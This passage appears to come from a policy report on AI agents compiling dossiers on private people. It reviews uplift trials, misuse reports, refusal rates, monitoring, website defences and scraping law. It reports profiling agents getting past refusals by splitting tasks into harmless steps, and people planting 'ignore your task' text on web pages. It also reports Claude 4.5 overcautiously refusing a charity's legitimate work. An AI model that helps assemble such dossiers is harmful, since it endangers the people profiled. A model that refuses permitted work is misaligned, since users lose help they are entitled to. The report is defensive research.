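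A trial with 160 people per group is feasible. If all 320 were professionals working four hours at $72 an hour, their fees would total about $92,000. Specialists will take part in such research. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 intelligence analysts, though it tested how well they spotted AI-generated images, not how well they investigated people.

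The choice of AI system matters as much as the choice of baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3 without a search tool got no facts about the volunteers right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one got about 7% right. Researchers who gave novices either model without search would probably have concluded that AI is useless for profiling, although an agent with search in the same study was right 93% of the time.

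### Lessons from hacking and biology trials

Researchers have run randomised uplift trials in other fields, but not in OSINT. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on hacking that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and set everyone the same three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

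AI may still have made a difference. Even if all 157 people had been novices, the margin of error on a difference between the two halves could have been about 16 points either way, and dividing them by skill made it wider. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would add. Its most useful finding for OSINT may be that novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, where AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to go on. Similar early gains would not show up in an OSINT trial that recorded only finished dossiers.

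Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), matched 40 people into pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. By contrast with the first trial, its researchers chose a model partly because it supported authorised work without frequent safety interruptions. An OSINT trial could include both kinds of system, and the difference in results would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

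Biologists have gone furthest in keeping AI away from the comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, a total of 160 hours. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones and blocked every known AI tool for the comparison group, including the AI summaries above search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them. The study's length also matters, because a single afternoon is a poor model of someone with a grudge, who may keep searching for months.

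The same result can also sound larger or smaller depending on how it is calculated. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. That is a rise of about 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times the original accuracy, and novices with AI still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong. The 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages.

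*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a tryout of a protocol on volunteers, argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help explain a result, for example by showing whether novices notice when an agent has merged two people into one profile. But a regulator choosing between restricting agents and restricting data sellers also needs to know roughly how large each effect is, and a few close observations can't show that.

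METR (2026) notes that the biology trial addressed a single threat, a novice attempting laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder because experts are scarce and success is harder to define. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. *Principles and Guidelines* summarises their difficulties as fast-changing models, shifting baselines, uneven skill with AI and settings that researchers can't isolate.

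### Measuring harm without causing it

Researchers could ask each volunteer before a trial which three things they would least want a hostile stranger to know, and score investigators only on finding those, rather than on how many facts they collect. One volunteer might choose the town where she lives, her workplace and the hour on Thursdays when she is alone in the parish hall. A dossier with 90 correct facts about her running times and education would then score zero.

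Researchers could separately study the next step, in which somebody acts on a dossier. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) presents participants with an ambiguous case that includes online searches, travel and purchases, each with a possible innocent explanation. Some participants see only the case, while others also see a simulated AI risk score. The study concerns judgement, not the collection of information, but its design would suit other decisions. For example, employers could read files on invented applicants, so that no real person's job was at stake, with a false accusation in half of the files. Researchers could then compare how often applicants with and without the accusation were offered an interview.

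Targets who resist are much harder to test. 爱范儿 describes an experiment that Paleka and colleagues ran with one volunteer, who planted reversible false details about himself online, including a paper acknowledgement thanking an invented girlfriend. 爱范儿 reports that the agent recognised the deliberate obfuscation and used only about 5% more of its budget because of the invented girlfriend. One person's decoys prove little, but researchers could use the method in a larger trial to test whether precautions work.

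### What misuse reports leave out

Misuse reports and experiments have almost opposite weaknesses. The reports describe real people whose intentions are often obvious, but they have no comparison group. When Anthropic judges that AI made an operation faster or larger, it has seen only what happened with Claude, so its investigators have to imagine what the same people would have done with another model, a search engine or more staff.

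The reports also lack the total number of misused accounts, and bans can rise while that total falls. If a provider caught a tenth of the accounts used for profiling one year and a quarter the next, a rise from 20 bans to 40 would mean that the true number fell from 200 to 160. Readers would need the detection rate to see this, but the provider can't know it because it would have to count the users it missed. The account holder also may not be the attacker. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the activity appeared under the victim's name.

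Companies also choose which cases to publish. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case someone copied a model's abilities. This may be because the safeguards on those models work, because few malicious users had access to them, or because detection failed. The published cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

If a provider enforces its rules more strictly, users may move to open models, where the provider can't see what they do. The number of bans could then fall while the number of people profiled stayed the same. Similarly, confirmed harm is rare in the reports because the provider's records usually end when the user copies the answer.

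The reports do show what real actors want, which researchers can otherwise only guess. Researchers built agents to find facts about strangers, whereas most of the officials Anthropic banned already had the data and wanted help reading it. A trial with paid volunteers would not have revealed that. One well-documented case also refutes the claim that nobody uses AI in a certain way, though even a hundred would not show how common that use is. The cases are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity seen elsewhere. For OSINT, that would mean connecting banned accounts with reports from people who had been stalked or defrauded. This could reveal much more about harm, but it would also create a sensitive file on victims.

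### Consent, secrecy and replication

Researchers can easily ask a named volunteer for consent, but this can be impossible in a deanonymization study, because they would first have to find out who the anonymous person is. Lermen and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using forum accounts whose owners had already linked them to their names, but they also tested real interviews. The Decoder reports that ETH Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The organisation that collected the interviews could have asked the participants for consent, and future studies might work through such an intermediary.

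The people who most need protection are the hardest to study. We would learn far more about stalking from a trial that recruited women in hiding than from one that recruited computer scientists, but the trial would also produce a file showing how to find each woman. Women who are no longer in danger could help design fictional cases instead, but the researchers would still have to put false traces online, where other people might take them for real. A trial with novices is also risky because it teaches half of them to investigate strangers.

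Researchers have mostly responded to the danger by withholding material. According to The Decoder, Lermen and colleagues are not releasing their attack code or processed datasets and have disclosed no identities. Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent. This protects people, but outsiders must take much of the research on trust. *Principles and Guidelines* ranks studies by how far others can check them, from disclosing what the researchers did, through sharing the materials, to independent verification and repetition. A study that withholds its agent can't reach the verification level, which requires shared materials. An outside auditor could still run the agent and inspect its answers under a confidentiality agreement, which would give readers some assurance.

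Another team can also repeat the experiment with its own agent and volunteers, which tests the conclusion better than rerunning the original code. The general finding is more likely to be reproduced than the exact figures. In a large review of social science that *Principles and Guidelines* cites, 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. OSINT studies are even harder to repeat exactly, because web pages change and companies retire models. Researchers could save every page the agent read, but the archive would contain everything needed to compile the volunteers' dossiers again.

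## What model providers can do

A company that sells research agents has to decide what its customers may do with them. It can write rules, train its models to refuse, screen requests, monitor accounts, reserve some answers for verified users, and test for invasive profiling before release. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Independent researchers have found refusal unreliable, and most of the evidence about account monitoring comes from the companies that do it.

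### What the rules forbid

In its rules for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic tells customers not to monitor or track people's online activities, behaviour or movements "without notification or consent". It also forbids compiling profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". Its rules for developers prohibit "sharing personal information without consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks companies' terms. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, tells users to "keep other people's personal information private", according to the same tracker.

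A rule against sharing covers much less than a rule against collecting, because it doesn't apply to a man who compiles a file on his former partner and shows it to nobody. Anthropic's rule on tracking may not cover him either if he asks only once where she works. The rule on profiles probably does, since almost any fact about someone's life could count as a personal circumstance. But a reading that broad would also forbid a reporter's file on a minister's property or a bank's check on a new client. Anthropic describes its list as examples, not a complete set of rules, so its staff and automated systems have to decide such cases.

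Anthropic has separate wording for police. In August 2025 its *Usage Policy Update* replaced exceptions for office tools and analysis that had made it hard to tell what police could do. The new wording does not change what is allowed, and it still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. An older Anthropic policy says the company can respond to a violation with a warning, a change to the customer's safety settings, or suspension. A warning may be enough for a careless recruiter, but a state security bureau that expects to lose its account has little reason to follow the rules.

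### Why a single request is hard to judge

Suppose Ana Verhoeven's former partner asks an assistant where she works. A patient who wants an appointment would ask the same question. Most steps in compiling a dossier could likewise serve a harmless purpose. The harm comes from combining the results and from what the user intends to do with them, and a single request usually reveals neither. Asking users for a reason helps only a little, because a stalker can lie and an honest journalist often can't prove what she is working on.

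Many providers use classifiers, programs that screen requests or answers for signs of misuse. A classifier for profiling would have to find a few dangerous users among many harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests about private individuals come from users who mean harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 900 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. If the provider refuses every flagged request, it will refuse about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains as long as harmful requests are rare and look like ordinary ones.

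This makes profiling different from the dangers that companies developed most of their safeguards for. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It describes five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Filtering the training data does little against an agent that can read live web pages. The others could help, but misuse is harder to identify in profiling because almost everyone sometimes looks up another person, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

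### Refusals with and without search

Chen and colleagues measured how often models refused to profile 30 researchers, all of whom had consented. They tried each model in several settings, from a plain chatbot to a research agent of the kind sold as "deep research". The table gives the share of attempts each model refused. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research product | The researchers' own agent |
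|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |

Several models refused most often when they had almost no correct information to reveal. Without search, no model got more than 7% of its facts right. GPT-4o refused 10% of requests without search and none with it, although 71% of its facts were then correct. With both search and reasoning, 92% of its facts were correct and it still refused no requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lacked a safeguard that recognises such requests, and that reasoning did not help the models recognise them.

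Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70%, 0%, 100% or 3% of the requests, depending on the setting. A refusal rate therefore can't safely be attributed to the model alone, since it describes a product that includes tools and instructions. A provider that tests only the plain chatbot may get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the agent it sells.

Some products that refused no requests were also inaccurate. Meta's research product returned about 18 claims per person, of which fewer than 1% were correct. Only this inaccuracy kept its users from learning much about anyone. As models improve, users will be able to learn more unless the company adds a safeguard.

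The tests are small, so a model that refuses none of 30 requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 10%. But the result also held beyond academics. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used an agent running GPT-4.1 to profile 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent refused none of the requests and found an average of 68 facts per volunteer that the volunteers confirmed.

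All these models are old, and the limited evidence on newer products is mixed. Lin, Pi and colleagues found in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often refused direct requests to compile a person's profile, but they investigated only members of their own team and give no refusal counts. The two Claude models that Desai and colleagues tested in late 2026 declined fewer than 2% of requests to name the author of a text, and Grok gave out home addresses with little resistance. Newer assistants may have learned to recognise a request for a full dossier while still answering narrower questions that lead to much the same information.

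Refusals also did not prevent Paleka and colleagues from producing about 140 long dossiers with an agent in 2026. Their volunteers had agreed to take part, so it wasn't wrong for a model to help. But a stalker can also claim to have consent, and a model usually can't check.

### Instructions that the models ignored

Providers could try to fix this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. A system prompt is easy to add and takes effect immediately, whereas retraining takes time. Chen and colleagues wrote one that told the model to refuse privacy-related tasks, and tested it on four models inside their own agent.

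The agent divided the work into four stages: judging which results were relevant, extracting facts from pages, updating the profile, and drawing conclusions from the whole. The researchers measured the instruction's effect at each stage separately, using between 389 and 510 requests at three of the stages and 586 at the other. They counted a request as stopped if the model refused or gave an answer too garbled for the agent to use. The instruction stopped about 7% of GPT-4o's requests at the last stage and none in the other 15 combinations of model and stage.

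Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to how the agent phrased its requests. At each stage, the agent gave the model a procedural task, such as extracting facts from a text, without directly asking it to profile someone. Office workers routinely give models the same kind of task. The model may have had no way to tell that the text concerned a private person whom a stranger was investigating.

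Privacy instructions failed in Chen and colleagues' test but worked much better in the experiments by Ko and colleagues and by Wen and Li, in which the agent could see the whole task. This suggests that instructions work when a single model can see the task's purpose, but fail when the software around the model splits the task into harmless pieces.

That is a serious limit, because anyone who can write a program can divide up the work. A customer who builds an agent through a provider's programming interface also normally writes the system prompt, and is unlikely to include an instruction to refuse. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' own system compiled detailed profiles of their team after the commercial assistants had refused. An instruction to refuse is probably most useful in ordinary consumer assistants, whose users type their requests directly and have no software of their own.

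### Monitoring sessions and accounts

A provider that examines a whole session can see the pieces together. Each request adds some evidence about the user, and the evidence combines by multiplication if the clues are independent:

odds of harm after all the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

Each L is how many times as common a clue is among harmful users as among harmless ones. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds are 1 to 999. A request for a private person's home address might be five times as common among harmful users, which alone raises the chance that the user is harmful to only about 0.5%. The user then asks when that person is alone, which might be 20 times as common. After a refusal, the user gives a different story about who he is, which might be five times as common. Together, the three clues multiply the odds by 500 and raise the chance to about one in three.

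That figure leaves too much doubt to justify reporting the user to the police, but is high enough for the assistant to stop helping and for a person to review the session. The true figure would be lower, because the clues in real sessions overlap. For example, an anxious brother might ask all three questions and change his wording after a refusal because he thought the assistant had misunderstood.

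Monitoring accounts over weeks helps more against people who profile in bulk, because their pattern of requests is hard to explain as idle curiosity. The office that used Claude for thousands of investigations a month left a long record of similar work, as did the state security bureau that requested a briefing every day. Anthropic says its investigators review suspicious activity, work out who is responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

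Ana's former partner leaves a much shorter record. If a provider flagged every account that investigated more than 20 private people in a month, it might catch the office, but it would miss him because he is interested in only one woman. It would also flag recruiters, landlords and reporters. Flagging repeated questions about the same private person would be more likely to catch him, but it would also flag biographers, worried parents, and women checking whether a violent man has moved closer.

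Such monitoring puts users' privacy at risk. A reporter's questions can reveal her story and her source before she publishes. To recognise repeated searches about one person, a provider has to keep a record of who looked up whom, which would be valuable to a government, a thief or a divorce lawyer. Anthropic says it shares findings with governments when relevant. That is reasonable when a foreign agency is planning an attack, but a dissident who investigates officials might object. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping records briefly, letting software do the first review, and requiring strong evidence before an employee reads anything.

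Simon Lermen, who worked on both the dossier and the deanonymization studies, wants AI companies to monitor how people use their tools and to build safeguards against unmasking, according to The Verge Today's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts* (2026). He and his colleagues had also doubted that companies could reliably block such use. These views are compatible, because monitoring can be worth having even if it catches only careless users and large operators.

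### Sharing warnings between companies

A banned user can open an account elsewhere, and a user who splits the work among several companies' models may leave no single company with enough evidence to act. Companies that fight malware have long dealt with this by exchanging indicators (traces such as server addresses, payment details or distinctive pieces of code). Anthropic says it shares what it learns with threat intelligence partners, governments and the public.

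Indicators work much better against organised operations than against a jealous former husband. A vendor with 16 accounts and its own servers leaves traces that another company can look for. The former husband has an ordinary email address and phone, and the only distinctive thing about his activity is the name of the woman he is looking for. If companies exchanged such names, they would create a list of people whom someone wants to find.

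Mistakes would also become more harmful. If one company bans a user by mistake, he can go to a competitor, but if all the companies share the accusation, he may lose access to every major assistant without knowing why. It therefore makes sense to share technical traces of bulk operations freely, but to share accusations against individuals only when the evidence is strong and the person can appeal.

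### Addresses, routines and other dangerous answers

Providers could also allow the research but block the most dangerous results. An assistant could describe a private person's career but not give her home address, phone number or daily movements. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require guessing the user's purpose. It would have prevented the answers that Grok gave in Futurism's test, and it would be only a small inconvenience to most honest users.

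An agent can infer personal details that nobody has written down, which makes them harder to filter. Paleka and colleagues report a volunteer whose home address appeared in his dossier, although he did not think it was recorded anywhere on the internet. A filter on finished answers might still catch the address, because the agent stated it outright. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent used posts that were not individually sensitive to work out a volunteer's weekly journeys between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. A filter for addresses might block the home location but miss the journeys, which could be more useful to someone who wanted to meet the volunteer alone.

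An assistant could endanger Ana just by naming a town. No provider can block the names of towns, and her clinic's address is on its website because patients need it. A filter would have to block information about her workplace that would be harmless to reveal about most people. She could tell the provider about the danger, but she would have to give it her new name or location and trust it to keep that information safe. Any list of people whom an assistant must not help to find has the same problem.

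Companies also have to stop their AI tools from revealing deleted information. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms with built-in AI features, and half explicitly used what people had published for the AI's inferences. In some incidents, AI tools continued to reveal details such as phone numbers after the original posts were gone. When the researchers reported their findings to the platforms, some did not reply, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it intended to fix the problem. This response is discouraging because deleting a stored copy when the original disappears is simpler than judging a stranger's motives.

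### Verified users and verified consent

A strict default would be easier to accept if people with a good reason could get past it. A provider could verify that someone works for a newspaper, a bank or a tracing charity and then give them fuller access. It could also attach conditions, such as requiring them to record why they opened each investigation.

Verifying who a user is doesn't establish what they will do. Several of the worst users in Anthropic's report really were police officers or officials, and would have passed an honest identity check. A provider would also have to choose which governments and employers to trust, and decide who counts as a journalist, even in countries where the state issues press cards. An application process could be easier for a large newspaper than for a freelance journalist investigating her local council.

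Providers can avoid some of these choices by verifying the subject's consent. A person who wants to know what strangers can find about her could prove her identity and have the agent profile her. An employer could send an applicant a request to approve a background check. Verified consent would also have let Google's research product accept requests to profile the volunteers in Chen and colleagues' study. But it would not help a reporter investigating a corrupt minister. An abuser who controls his partner's phone could also approve a request for her, so a careful system would need a delay and a second way of reaching her.

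### How strict the default should be

In the study by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of the volunteers favoured refusal and 14% favoured help, according to 爱范儿. If all 89 who read their dossiers answered, about 37 people chose refusal, 12 chose help and 40 took a position in between. The margin of error on the 42% is about ten points either way, so the result does not show a majority for a general ban.

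These people had also just read thousands of words about themselves. A survey of tenants who had lost a deposit to a dishonest landlord might give the opposite result. When Chen and colleagues asked 60 people whether investigating public information invades privacy, the answers ranged from no invasion to a severe one. The participants agreed more about the results, rating patterns assembled from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from one source.

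Given that difference, a sensible default would be for an assistant to answer ordinary questions about a private person's work and public activities, but decline to assemble a broad profile or look for their home, family, health or routine without evidence of consent or a verified professional purpose. It could answer more freely about politicians and company directors when the question concerns their public role. This default would still hinder some people with good reasons to search, such as relatives of missing persons, who would need a quick way to reach a human reviewer or an organisation that can search on their behalf.

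Too much caution does more than inconvenience users. When an assistant refuses a charity's legitimate work, as Claude 4.5 did in Ko and colleagues' experiment, the charity may move to a product with no safeguards and use it for sensitive cases. A provider should therefore count wrongly refused requests as failures and publish them alongside the harmful requests that its models answered.

### Testing before release

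The computing for the pre-release tests that Paleka and colleagues propose would cost very little. A provider could run a new model on all seven volunteers and their 88 questions for about $490, at $70 per person, the larger budget in the comparison with investigators. Recruiting more volunteers, checking the answers and protecting the results would cost far more, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

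A useful test would give a model matched pairs of requests. For example, a woman wants to check her new physiotherapist's qualifications, and a man asks about the same physiotherapist but mentions that she has left him and won't answer his calls. The model should help the woman but not the man, whose request contains a warning sign. Testers should also try the product as customers will use it, with search switched on, and with the same job divided into steps. Testing only the chatbots without search would have made the old models' refusal rates look quite good.

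The test also has to be large enough. If a model helps with none of n harmful requests, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A test of 30 requests with no failures therefore shows only that the model probably fails less than 10% of the time, and a company would need about 300 with no failures to support a claim of less than 1%. Even a 1% failure rate gives little protection if a user can ask a hundred times, so testers should record what happens when someone persists.

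A standard test would let outsiders compare companies. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The list covers 25 risks in five domains and comes with a six-stage scale for grading incidents. The group aims to have benchmarks in 2027. Such a benchmark should measure separately whether an agent leaks its own user's data and whether it investigates other people on the user's behalf, because an agent could protect its user's data very well and still be very useful to stalkers.

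It is less clear what a provider should do about a bad result. Finding and connecting facts about a person takes much the same ability as researching a disease or a company, so a provider can't remove the first ability without losing the second. A high score on the 88 questions would mainly be a reason to require stronger safeguards. Until those safeguards work, a provider could release the chatbot but delay the research agent, or limit searches about people to verified users.

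### Models that nobody can switch off

None of these measures restrict someone who runs an open model on their own computer. The developer has no account to ban or log to review, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer's last chance to act is before publishing the model's files, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can correct a mistake later.

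Chen and colleagues' agent found about 89 correct facts per person with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it found only about 15, along with four false ones. So a user whom Google had banned would have got a much poorer profile from Qwen3. But the human experts also averaged about 15 facts, and open models have improved since then.

A closed model's safeguards can still delay people and discourage those with little skill or determination. Running a large model at home takes expensive hardware and some technical knowledge. Many people therefore rent open models from hosting companies, which can set rules, monitor accounts and ban users much as Anthropic does. Ana's former partner would have to find such a service or learn to run a model himself, and he might give up. An intelligence service like Mali's would have no difficulty doing either. Paleka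 and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals".

Even an agent on a private computer depends on other companies for its information. It has to query search engines, open websites and sometimes buy records from data sellers, and each of these companies can limit what it gets.

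## What websites, data sellers and the law can do

People and companies that publish or sell personal information can make it harder to collect. An obstacle that doubles the price of a $16 search costs a company profiling 100,000 people an extra $1.6 million, but costs a stalker only an extra $16, so raising the price works mainly against bulk profiling. Protecting one person from someone determined to find her requires making the dangerous information unavailable. Most measures also hinder archives, researchers and ordinary readers.

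### Walls, limits and crawler rules

A login wall shows pages only to people with an account, so the site can record which account read which profile and close any that appears automated. A rate limit caps how many pages a visitor can open in a given time. If a forum allowed 60 profile pages an hour, one visitor would need 62 days to copy 89,000 profiles, the number Lermen and colleagues searched in their main test, though a hundred accounts could do it in about 15 hours. The limit would not affect Ana Verhoeven's former partner, who wants only ten pages about her.

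Blocking scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) would also affect people who collect pages for honest reasons. To a website, a human rights investigator who saves posts before someone deletes them looks much like a scraper, and a web archive can't preserve a page it can't open. A site could offer approved researchers a separate way in, but the site would then decide who may study it.

Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors may read. Obeying it is voluntary. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, reports that site owners barred AI crawlers completely more often than any other bots in 2025. In the same year, page requests that AI tools made on a user's behalf rose more than 15-fold. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that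 probed government sites for public data, sometimes in breach of explicit usage policies.

A company like Cloudflare can block a visitor instead of asking it to stay away. In July 2026 it let all its customers set separate rules for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. Cloudflare (2026) defines agents as automated activity carried out in real time on a person's behalf. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September, new sites would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers. Owners can change these settings.

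The default protects publishers' income more than it protects the people they write about. A clinic's staff page or a parish newsletter probably carries no advertisements, so agents could still read it unless somebody changed the settings. An agent may also learn a blocked page's contents from search results.

Few sites can risk blocking Google's crawler, because they might disappear from Google's search results. Google uses the crawler both for search and for training AI. In 2025 it made 4.5% of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, more than all other AI bots together. A site loses hardly any readers by blocking a small search service, so strict crawler rules tend to favour Google, which already dominates search.

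### Agents that sign their requests

Rules about agents work only if a site can tell which visitors are agents. Most agents that identify themselves do so with a label in each request, called a user-agent string, or by their network address. Anyone can copy the label, and companies that rent computers from the same cloud service may share a block of addresses.

Meunier and Major (2026), engineers at Cloudflare and Google, instead propose a cryptographic signature in their draft internet standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block everything signed under that address. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the first products the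 company classified as signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether they mean well or whether the site has authorised them. Signing is optional, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients" that want sites to recognise them.

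The signature also identifies the agent product, not the person using it. If Ana's former partner sent a signed agent to her clinic's website, the clinic would see the same signature as if a patient had used that agent to check the opening hours. The main benefit would come afterwards, because a site that noticed a run of suspicious requests could report them to the agent's provider, which can look up the account.

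Under the draft, a site may answer an unsigned request by asking for a signature. Sites that insisted on one would shut out hobbyists, small archives and new search services that hadn't adopted the system, or would let them in but treat them as unknown visitors. An agent using an ordinary browser might still get in by passing for a human visitor.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the law on scraping

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley. The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November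 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law.

In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission regardless of what its users had allowed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It concluded that Perplexity had not itself "accessed" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026) and sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling also covers the Californian law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result because users, not Perplexity, operate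 the tool.

The dispute was about shopping, but the reasoning could matter for profiling. Suppose someone sends an agent into his own social media account to read what his acquaintances share with their contacts. If he counts as the one accessing the site, the network will struggle to use the CFAA against the company that made the agent, though it can still close his account. The ruling may not extend to every research agent. Comet's assistant works at the user's direction inside a browser, whereas some research agents run for hours on their provider's computers, which makes it easier to argue that the provider is accessing the site.

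The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that copying pages anyone can open without an account probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LinkedIn later won on its claim that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement. In 2024 a federal judge in California decided that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from copying public pages while logged out. Requiring a login therefore changes a site's legal position as well as its technical one, because everyone who logs in has agreed to the terms.

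Late in 2025 Reddit and Google sued companies they accused of copying Google's search results in bulk. They relied on copyright law's ban on bypassing certain technical barriers. All these cases protect the websites' interests. A person whose profile a scraper has copied isn't a party to the site's terms with the scraper, and if the site settles for a licence fee, the copying continues with the site's permission.

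### What publishers can leave out

Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers reduce what an agent can find. Sites could link a person's profiles on different services only if that person asks. They could also remove metadata, the hidden details in a file, such as where a photograph was taken. Where readers don't need full names or rare usernames, sites could leave them out, for instance by giving only prize winners' initials.

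Removing metadata is the easiest first step. The researchers examined 49 PDF files and 49 images that their agent had collected. Fifteen of the PDFs listed their author and the software that produced them, and seven images still contained camera data, in some cases including a location. A website can strip this data automatically, and ordinary readers will see no difference. But this makes war footage harder for investigators to verify, because metadata can help establish when and where someone filmed it. A platform could keep the original file and release it to a court or a recognised investigator.

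Names are harder to leave out because prize winners usually want theirs in the announcement. But Ana's parish could thank "everyone who locks up the hall" without saying who does it on Thursdays.

The researchers proposed these measures without testing them, but their other results allow a rough estimate of the effect. In their study of volunteers from varied backgrounds, the 68 confirmed facts per person came from about nine pages. If every page contributed equally and none repeated another, removing one would eliminate about a ninth of the profile, though the usual loss is probably smaller because pages overlap. Removing a page that connects two accounts could eliminate far more, since the agent might then never find the second account.

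Lermen and colleagues note that the only remedy that generally worked for supposedly anonymous data tables was not to release them. A forum can't do that, because it exists to publish posts. It could let members hide posts after a year, but a programmer with an unusual error message might then lose the only page that explains it. Old posts would also survive in archives and other copies.

### Removing results from searches

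The *Google Spain* ruling, about a 1998 newspaper notice of a man's debt, lets Europeans ask search engines to remove results for their names. The court that issued it ruled in 2019 that Google must remove such results from its European versions but not worldwide. Outside Europe, Google accepts requests to remove some results that show a person's home address or phone number.

Removing a page from search results makes it harder to find through a casual search, which is how most people look someone up. It helps less against an agent that uses several search services, because the person the page describes has to ask each service to remove it. That person also has to know the page exists, and each company has to judge whether the public has a good reason to find it.

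Some European courts have gone further and ordered changes to the page itself. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order that a newspaper replace a driver's name with a single letter in its online archive's copy of an article about a fatal road accident in 1994. The driver had served his sentence and held no public office, so the result seems fair, but historians who rely on the online archive will be using an altered record.

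### Decoys and planted text

People sometimes try to protect themselves by adding false information. In the decoy trial that 爱范儿 describes, the agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer had deliberately obscured information. Changing his birth year and home town had no effect, and inventing a girlfriend added only about $5 to the cost of an average dossier. He would need 20 equally successful decoys to double that cost, and that many would also mislead his friends and employers.

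More elaborate decoys might work better, but a false address can endanger whoever lives there. Readers may also become more curious about someone if they learn from a dossier that the person tried to hide.

Chen and colleagues tested another defence, in which people add text to their own web pages to disrupt any AI system that reads it. Some of the text told the model to ignore its task, and some supplied invented facts. The researchers tried each kind separately and both together on four models. Ten of the 12 combinations of text and model never worked, and the other two worked 0.23% of the time.

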